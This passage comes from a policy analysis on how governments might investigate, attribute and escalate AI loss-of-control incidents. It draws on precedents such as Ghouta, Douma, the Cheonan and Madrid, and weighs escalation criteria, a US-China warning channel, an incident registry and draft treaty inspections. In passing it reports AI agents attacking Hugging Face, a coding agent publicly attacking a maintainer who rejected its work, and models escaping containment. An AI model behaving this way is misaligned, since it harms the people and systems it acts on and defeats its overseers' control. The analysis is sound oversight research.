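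By the end of November 2026, nobody had set up either kind of body. One obstacle was the lack of a treaty. Davis and colleagues report that the US government had ruled out supporting an arms control agreement for cyber weapons. But they designed the consortium to work without a treaty, so the lack of one cannot be the whole explanation. Governments with good intelligence also benefit from choosing when to accuse an attacker. If an independent body named the attacker first, these governments would face pressure to respond whether or not they were ready.

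The mix of companies RAND suggested soon became politically impossible. The study's examples of possible members included Kaspersky and the Chinese firm Huawei. Three months after publication, the US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, and in 2019 it put Huawei on a trade blacklist. An AI consortium with both American and Chinese laboratories would face the same problem today.

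Other arrangements now do parts of this work. Groups of allied governments jointly accuse attackers, as several did over NotPetya in 2018. Microsoft helped found the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva in 2019. The institute assists victims and documents attacks, but it has not become the body Microsoft once proposed. UN talks on conduct in cyberspace ended in July 2025 with an agreement to create a permanent forum. Governments can discuss attribution there, but the forum cannot investigate attacks.

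### From event to published finding

| Case | Event | Published finding | Time taken | What the finding covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta | 21 August 2013 | 16 September 2013 | 26 days | Somebody used sarin |
| Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | 12 April 2018 | 39 days | Identity of the nerve agent |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Attack ended 13 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 44 days | What the agents did and how they reasoned |
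| *Cheonan* | 26 March 2010 | 20 May 2010 | 55 days | A North Korean torpedo sank the ship |
| Ltamenah, sarin | 30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 3 years | Syria's air force dropped the bomb |
| Douma | 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months | A Syrian helicopter dropped the cylinders |

The three fastest inquiries had access to important evidence and did not have to say which government was responsible. The inquiry into the sinking of the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, was an exception because it did identify the government responsible. South Korea led the investigation, brought in foreign experts, and recovered parts of a torpedo from the seabed. Because South Korea controlled the wreck, the team could name North Korea as the attacker within eight weeks without entering that country.

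The Security Council condemned the attack on the *Cheonan* in July 2010 but did not blame North Korea, which denied involvement. Davis and colleagues therefore go too far in crediting the *Cheonan* team's technical evidence with producing general agreement that its finding was credible. The team was fast and probably right, but its close ties to the victim made its finding easier to reject.

If the attribution team had already had a mandate, it could have reported on Ltamenah in early 2018, but that would still be far too slow for State A. The OpenAI investigation is a better guide to how long an investigation would take, though an investigation that had to negotiate access with a hostile government would probably take longer.

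### A provisional finding within days

Air accident investigators already report in two stages. Annex 13 requires a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. Preliminary reports usually give the established facts and leave the cause for later.

Three months after the attack in Douma, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission published an interim report. Laboratories had found chlorinated chemicals in some samples but no nerve agent. The mission took another eight months to conclude that the weapon was probably chlorine gas. It did not have to retract the interim report, which had gone little beyond the laboratory results.

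In State A's case, a provisional report after five days could establish that intruders had disrupted the hospital, the port and the bank, and might say that AI agents had probably done it. It should normally leave open whether humans ordered the disruption and whether the agents are now under human control.

Investigators who go further risk a serious early error. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government immediately blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. The Security Council accepted the victim state's claim before anyone could check it, and unanimously passed a resolution that same day naming ETA as the perpetrator. The bombers turned out to be jihadists.

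Early accusations are sometimes right. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the 2015 attack on the country's power grid before the energy ministry had set up a commission to investigate, as Davis and colleagues recount. The United States later charged Russian military officers with that attack. But at the time, other governments could not tell whether Ukraine had evidence or was blaming the obvious enemy.

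Whether to wait for the full report depends on what a government plans to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provisional finding of lost control has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that waiting 40 days for the full report would reduce the chance of acting on a false finding to 5%. F is again the cost of acting on a false finding, and D is the cost of one more day of disruption. Waiting saves 0.15 × F on average. It also costs 0.8 × 40 × D, because there is an 80% chance that A really has lost control and that acting now would have ended the disruption. Waiting is better only if

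F > (0.8 × 40 × D) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 213 × D.

A government should therefore wait if a mistake would do more harm than about 213 further days of disruption. Forcing A's data centres offline might well do that much harm. The government could block traffic from a few known servers on the provisional finding, because that would do less harm.

The calculation leaves out how a first finding can influence the second. Investigators who have publicly blamed State A may be slow to notice evidence that clears it, and governments that have acted on the finding will not want to hear that evidence. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's advisory group took six years to revise its account. An AI body could guard against this by announcing the dates of its updates in advance and having people who did not write the provisional report review it. It should also send each correction to everyone who received the original.

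### When an incident should go to other governments

Somebody also has to decide which incidents warrant an international response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments had no agreed list of warning signs, and developers' safety frameworks handled escalation differently. Detection depended mainly on developers' tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. The US agencies' October 2026 definition of a control incident helps an operator recognise a problem but does not specify when a government should alert its neighbours.

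Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to fill this gap. They took 27 features that regulators might consider and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order. The assessor asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the rules exclude that type of case. Three kinds of event then go straight to international coordination, even if nobody has been harmed yet: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. This copies the WHO's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox.

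For other incidents, the assessor looks for a pattern of related cases, then considers how severe the harm is, whether it can spread across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. A final criterion covers near misses. The possible results are "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) and "discard".

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". A state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude qualified for immediate escalation. An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, qualified only for an alert, because researchers found it before anyone was known to have done serious damage.

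The results are encouraging, but the test was small, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. Two of the five escalations involved sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither met the numerical threshold for severity in any single category of harm, so the assessors had to judge many smaller harms together. This seems sensible, but another team might have decided differently.

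The test also provides little evidence about State A. Its only loss-of-control incident, in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting the agent's work, produced an alert. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have met the criteria for escalation, but perhaps not until OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers can see the early signs of most incidents but have the least incentive to report them.

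The rule on excluded cases could also let State A avoid escalation. The framework adds no exclusions but applies those in existing law, which often exempts military AI. The assessors therefore discarded a case about Israel's use of AI to select targets. If A's defence ministry ran the agents, the same rule could end the assessment at the second step. An international trigger should depend on the effects abroad, regardless of who owns the system.

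Existing laws set an even higher threshold in some respects. Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53 as making the theft of a model's weights a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also generally requires harm to have occurred. By then a stolen or escaped model may already be running in several countries.

The criteria leave out intent because responders can rarely establish it at the start. This is the right choice for State A. Otherwise, its neighbours would have to show that no human had ordered the attack before they could request an inquiry, and that is what the inquiry is meant to determine.

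### What the current proposals could add

The United States and China have gone furthest towards creating a way to send warnings. On 25 September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

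Such a channel could carry a claim of lost control within minutes but offers no way to check it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an incident was not a deliberate attack. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side could verify that promise through the channel.

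The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement shows how private warnings can help. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often made dangerous manoeuvres close to one another. The agreement banned some of these, let the two sides take up disputes through their naval attachés, and required annual reviews. Scott Collard, a US naval officer, recommends it as a model for handling cyberattacks in a chapter of *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), because private talks reduced the pressure on governments to respond in public. The comparison is limited because both crews had seen the near collision at sea. If American AI agents damaged a Chinese port, China would have its own record of the damage but not of the agents' instructions.

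On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They want developers to report every security incident in which containment fails, and they want the body to eventually publish the reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. A registry could help investigators recognise a model's earlier behaviour. But it would contain only what developers had noticed and chosen to disclose, so investigators would still need the power to inspect.

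Yann LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Other countries need to know about an escape whatever caused it, so this disagreement does not weaken the case for a registry. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would also include incident reporting, but this is still only an idea.

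The UN's scientific panel has no inspectors. National AI security institutes have suitable experts, but their access to models can depend on other governments. CNA reports that the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October. An institute in that position could not count on seeing an American model during an inquiry.

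Only *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* provides for compulsory inspections. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is meant to illustrate how governments could ban superintelligence. A majority of a 15-member council could order a challenge inspection. The UN Security Council's five permanent members would have seats but no vetoes. The accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

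This is much faster than the chemical weapons timetable, but the draft has weaknesses. An inspection needs a majority in favour, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so a government could reject inspectors while its logs disappeared, unless it had approved a list beforehand. The inspections also concern activities that raise the risk of somebody creating superintelligence, so the council might have no grounds to act if State A lost control of an ordinary model that it had trained within the treaty's limits.

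The draft would also let members sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort if they had "credible evidence" of a banned project. They would not have to check that evidence through the treaty's own inspections first.

Nobody has formally begun negotiating such a treaty. The nearest opportunity is Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree on an AI compact. His principles include independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could commit the two most important governments to admit investigators. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at Shenzhen, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges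 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.
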